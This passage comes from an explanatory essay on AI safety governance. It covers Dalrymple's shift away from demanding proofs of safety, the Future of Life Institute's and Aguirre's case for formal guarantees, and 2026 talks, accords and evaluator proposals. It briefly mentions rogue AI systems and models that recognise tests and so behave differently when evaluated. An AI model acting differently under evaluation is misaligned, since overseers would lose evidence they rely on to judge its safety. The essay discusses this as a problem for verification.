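He has found another use for the proofs. He expects many well-aligned AI systems and some rogue ones, and he expects the aligned systems will be able to form a coalition against the rogues if they can prove things to each other. He expects AI systems, not governments, to be the main users of the tools ARIA is building.

Dalrymple still thinks the United States and China can cooperate, and more easily than most Americans expect. He would like them to agree to stop releasing the weights of their most advanced models and to offer those models only with classifiers that block catastrophic uses. Both countries could accept this and keep competing on AI. The agreement would not require a proof of safety, although each country would want a way to confirm that the other's classifiers were working.

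Dalrymple's argument depends heavily on alignment continuing to go well, and much of the evidence for that comes from how models behave. Behaviour is hard to interpret if models can recognise tests, and a rival government has even less reason to trust this evidence. Dalrymple includes the possibility that he is wrong about AI systems tending towards wisdom as one of the five dangers that make up his 5% estimate. He also said that a serious accident, clearly different from misuse, could make governments reconsider a halt.

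### Why others still want guarantees

Bengio has continued to work on guarantees since Dalrymple's change of view, and LawZero published its formal safety case for the Predictor in mid-2026. That work could eventually provide evidence for a treaty, but it does not propose one. The fullest case for making proof a legal condition is still the one the Future of Life Institute published in 2025.

The institute argues that a country which imposed such a condition would not be overtaken, because uncontrollable AGI is a greater threat to the country that builds it than any adversary is. Any advantage from building AGI first would therefore be very short-lived. Once governments recognise this, the institute expects them to set standards at home and cooperate to stop others. It notes that people have already banned human cloning and biological weapons, even though both could have been useful or profitable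 to someone.

It also predicted that AI would soon transform the writing of code and proofs. That prediction has held up well, but developers still have no specification for a general-purpose system, so none could meet the institute's standard for AGI today.

Aguirre also argues that if AGI offers large benefits that safer tools can't provide, people can still have most of them later, once someone can guarantee its safety. If they rush and it goes wrong, they may not get a second chance. He accepts that waiting has a real downside, because it would delay some cures for diseases. In *Engineering the future*, he proposes that the American government pay for a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings. Researchers would develop ways to prove that AI systems have particular features, such as an off-switch, and use AI to rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form.

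Much of that programme would be useful even without a treaty, and it overlaps with the cybersecurity work that ARIA now funds. Aguirre and Dalrymple therefore agree on much of what engineers should do next, and disagree mainly about whether governments will hold back the most powerful systems in the meantime.

Both the Future of Life Institute and Dalrymple expect states to cooperate if they recognise a severe danger. The institute hopes states will soon recognise one, whereas Dalrymple thinks perceptions are moving the other way. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should justify a halt, but concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to one. Clearer evidence of danger might settle this disagreement, though a better proof checker would not. Better ways of detecting secret projects might also settle it, because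 they would make an agreement safer to sign.

### Official practice in 2026

Governments and AI companies have so far preferred talks and auditors to proofs of safety. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The reported terms set no standard of evidence for safety, which an incident channel does not require, and do not mention formal guarantees.

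On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The reported terms do not require a company to produce a proof of safety, although an auditor could in principle run a proof checker.

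Earlier that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, according to the Indian news agency ANI. These statements suggest that more support for slowing down remains than Dalrymple believed, at least among company leaders. But the essay's three steps don't include formal guarantees. An evaluator inside a company can learn far more than an outside tester, but a foreign government would still have to trust the evaluator's findings.
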